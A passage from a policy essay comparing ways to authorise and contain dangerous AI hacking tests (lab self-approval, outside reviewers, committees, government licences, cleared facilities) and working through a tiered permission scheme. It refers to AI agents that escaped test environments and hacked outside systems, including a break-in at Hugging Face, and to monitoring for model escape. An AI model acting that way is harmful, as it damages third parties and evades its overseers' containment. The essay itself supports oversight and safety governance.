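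Committees can become overcautious because their members expect to be blamed for a test that goes wrong but not for one that never happens. A majority vote with a deadline reduces this risk. The lab should remain liable for an approved test, since otherwise approval could make it less careful.

### A government licence

Several groups want Congress to make developers pass a test before releasing a model. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* from 2025 would base permits on independent private audits. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed a mandatory evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. On 4 December 2026, Hamza Chaudhry published the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety tests before systems "are used or deployed" and ban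 the most dangerous systems. The word "used" could extend the testing requirement to models that a lab never releases.

These proposals would increase the amount of hacking elicitation, because a model can't pass a test of its hacking ability until somebody has tried to make it hack. They focus on whether the model may be sold or used, and leave open who permits the test itself. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that in May, when the White House was considering mandatory vetting, its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. The FDA also controls drug trials. A company must tell the agency before giving a new drug to people for the first time, and may generally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. A licence for hacking tests could work the same way.

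Other proposals concern the power to stop a model. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lieu adds that regulators could take milder steps first, such as limiting access, and that companies would have to report certain incidents and preserve the model's weights and records. Those records would help investigators, but the power to order a shutdown would have made little difference in July, because not even OpenAI knew during the attack that its agents were responsible.

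American law makes licensing difficult. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports approval rules for dangerous AI but says the largest obstacle to them is the limits on how agencies make rules. Restrictions on research information face a harder problem because courts are hostile to "prior restraints", or bans on speech before it happens. A licence to run a test would be closer to an approval rule, since it would control what a lab does, not what it publishes.

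### Cleared facilities only

A government could also run the most dangerous tests itself instead of leaving them to the labs. In May, the US national cyber director proposed a centre for evaluating models within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lawfare's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. CAISI already receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, and Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

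Thurnherr and colleagues propose criteria for deciding which tests government should develop. Their memo doesn't cover who should authorise tests, but the same criteria apply. They would have public bodies develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because this may require classified information and deep access to the model. For hacking tests that use only prompts, they would fund outside organisations and perhaps require labs to build some tests too, because much of the expertise is private and little of the information is classified.

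By these criteria, the case for using a government facility is stronger for training a model to hack better than for running one on a cyber range, because training requires access to the weights. But the facility would hold a second copy of those weights, giving thieves another target. A government can also make the same mistakes as a lab, as AISI's July tests showed. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against letting a public institute become a "single point of failure", since it might lose its funding.

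### The five arrangements compared

| | Technical knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability to possible victims | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab alone | Highest | Severe | Hours | Almost none | That lab |
| Reviewer who can object | High, if the reviewer sees plans and records | Moderate, higher if the lab chooses and pays | Days | An objection leaves a record | Labs that agree or that a law covers |
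| Standing committee | Depends on its members | Lower, if outsiders are the majority | Days to weeks | Members can represent them | Labs that agree or that a law covers |
| Government licence | Low until the agency hires experts | Political pressure | Weeks to months | Courts and legislature | Every lab in the country |
| Cleared facility | High in a few places | Agencies may want the results for attacks | Weeks, longer if there is a queue | Weak if the work is secret | Models that labs hand over |

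An outside reviewer is the best choice for most tests. The main question is whether the model can reach anything outside the test environment, which a competent engineer can check in a day or two. A committee makes more sense when people disagree about whether a test is worth running at all, because that depends on what risks other people should have to accept.

None of the five has much power over foreign developers or over a model whose weights are already public. Axios reported in April that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected open-source and Chinese developers to match Mythos's hacking ability within six to twelve months. This is a serious objection to any rule meant to keep models from having the ability at all, but a weaker one to a rule about tests, which aims only to prevent a lab from harming strangers while it measures its model. American labs caused several of the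 known accidents, and American rules could have prevented those even if no Chinese lab followed them.

### The case against new permission rules

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several security professionals who think the labs mainly need to apply what their field already knows. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, says companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, with some loss of speed and capability. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, sees no chance of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need specialised machines that exist almost only in data centres. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's NCSC, rejected Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, partly because Amodei didn't explain how the swarm would escape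 law enforcement.

They are probably right that ordinary controls would have prevented the accidents. Closing the connection would have been enough in Anthropic's four incidents. But the labs knew about such controls before July and failed to apply them properly. Johnson's experts also criticise the absence of federal oversight and truly independent review. Their argument therefore supports simple containment rules more than having no rules.

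Delay is a bigger problem. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI will help defenders only if they can use it quickly and widely. Suppose a lab needs to run four hacking tests, each depending on the last result, before it can warn defenders what its model can do. If each test needs a licence that takes 30 days, the licences delay the warning by 120 days, by which time attackers may be able to download a model with the same ability. A reviewer who takes two days per test would delay it by eight. This is a good reason to set short review deadlines and to exempt routine tests.

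Opponents also argue that voluntary cooperation works. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government doesn't need coercive power because CAISI already tests models before release with the labs' consent. It cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which labs would share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. That would give the government time to prepare, but it would not cover a lab's earlier tests. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, says voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and wants mandatory incident reports, power to investigate serious cases, and more visibility into internal use. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, likewise wants the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation. Investigating before regulating would not delay any tests,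 and it could show which rules are worth having.

The most troubling objection concerns the government's own motives. A spy agency that attacks foreign networks might approve a reckless test because it wants the exploits, or classify a result that defenders need. The NSA already helps decide which models count as covered under the June order. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes AI hacking as a new frontier for partnerships between government and private firms, so a lab's regulator might even be its customer. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, questions whether US intelligence agencies and the military are meeting their duties to be transparent and accountable as they adopt AI.

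Civilian agencies have conflicts too. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on military and surveillance uses of Claude. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Officials willing to retaliate like this could use a licence to punish a lab. The Brennan Center also says that AI developers who want exemptions have donated to Trump or his projects. CISA, the obvious civilian candidate, has lost a third of its staff. Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) notes that the government's testing centre, best known as CAISI, has changed its name twice and is still part of the Commerce Department.

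These conflicts are a reason to choose the authority carefully. The Brennan Center says only Congress can create and fund an independent body to test models and perhaps license them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but require disclosure and access to the courts. LawAI also wants a statute, after the sudden export ban on Anthropic's models in June. A spy agency could advise the independent body on what foreign attackers can do, but have no vote. Until Congress acts, labs could set up a reviewer or a committee by contract. This would keep politicians and spies out of the decision, but a lab could leave at any time.

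### A tiered scheme, worked through

No single arrangement suits every hacking test. In her testimony on biology, Pannu described a tiered approach from a National Academies workshop, in which risky research gets further assessment and the rest proceeds freely. The illustrative scheme below applies the same idea to hacking, and all its deadlines and numbers are invented.

| Test | Who permits it | If nobody replies in time |
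|---|---|---|
| Routine exercise on known flaws | The lab | No reply needed |
| Unreleased model, safeguards off, simulated network | The lab, unless an outside reviewer objects within two working days | The test may start |
| Further training to hack better | A standing committee, within ten working days | The test may not start |

Suppose a lab wants to know how well its newly trained model hacks. It begins with 200 exercises built from software flaws that already have patches, with the model's safeguards on and no internet connection in the sandbox. The team's manager approves the exercises the same day. Before they start, she records the model, tasks, time limit and network settings in a register that outsiders can inspect. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a similar requirement to register internal evaluations in advance. Outside approval would delay these exercises and prevent very little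 harm.

The tier can't depend on the tasks alone. ExploitGym also consists of known flaws, so the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in would have looked routine if judged by its task list. In this scheme, a test would move up a tier if the lab switched off the classifiers or used an unusually persistent research model, as OpenAI did, or if the test had an internet connection.

The team next wants to switch off the safeguards and let the model attack a simulated company network for two days. It sends its plan to a reviewer chosen by a public body. The reviewer watches the model try to escape under supervision, checks the network settings and confirms that someone will monitor the run. If she finds an open connection, she objects, and the lab can't start until it closes the connection or persuades the committee that she is wrong. She can also halt the run if an alert suggests that the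 model has escaped. The lab no longer makes the final decision on containment at this stage because a mistake would hurt people outside the lab, and its deadline gives it a reason to overlook one.

Finally, the team proposes to train the model on records of its successful attacks. This would make the model a better attacker, so the lab now needs the committee's approval before it starts. Five of the committee's seven members come from outside the lab, and approval takes four votes. The lab must name an adversary who could soon do the same training, and explain how it will guard the new weights and when it will delete them.

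If the lab plans to publish the model's weights, the committee would usually approve the test. If the weights will stay on the lab's servers, the committee might ask the lab to try the training on an older model first. The larger the gain, the stronger the case for going further, but the committee would also have to consider how likely the weights are to be stolen. Thurnherr and colleagues think the risk of a leak justifies testing some closed models as if they were open. For a model already rated Critical, the committee could insist on a security-cleared facility, since foreign spy services would especially want to steal the trained version. The government would then decide whether to permit the test, because few companies can protect a file from a spy service.

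The lab would be liable for harm in every tier, even if the tests had been approved. Reviewers would be liable only for false or careless statements about what they had checked. Even that might discourage small firms from reviewing, and Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public institutes could take on some liability for outside evaluators in the short term.

The scheme's weak point is that the lab decides which tier a test belongs to. If the lab wrongly registers 10 of 200 tests as routine, an auditor who checks 10 entries at random has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the errors. Checking 40 entries raises the chance to 90 percent. This audit would miss any test that the lab never registers, so the auditor would also need to compare the register with the lab's records of computer use.
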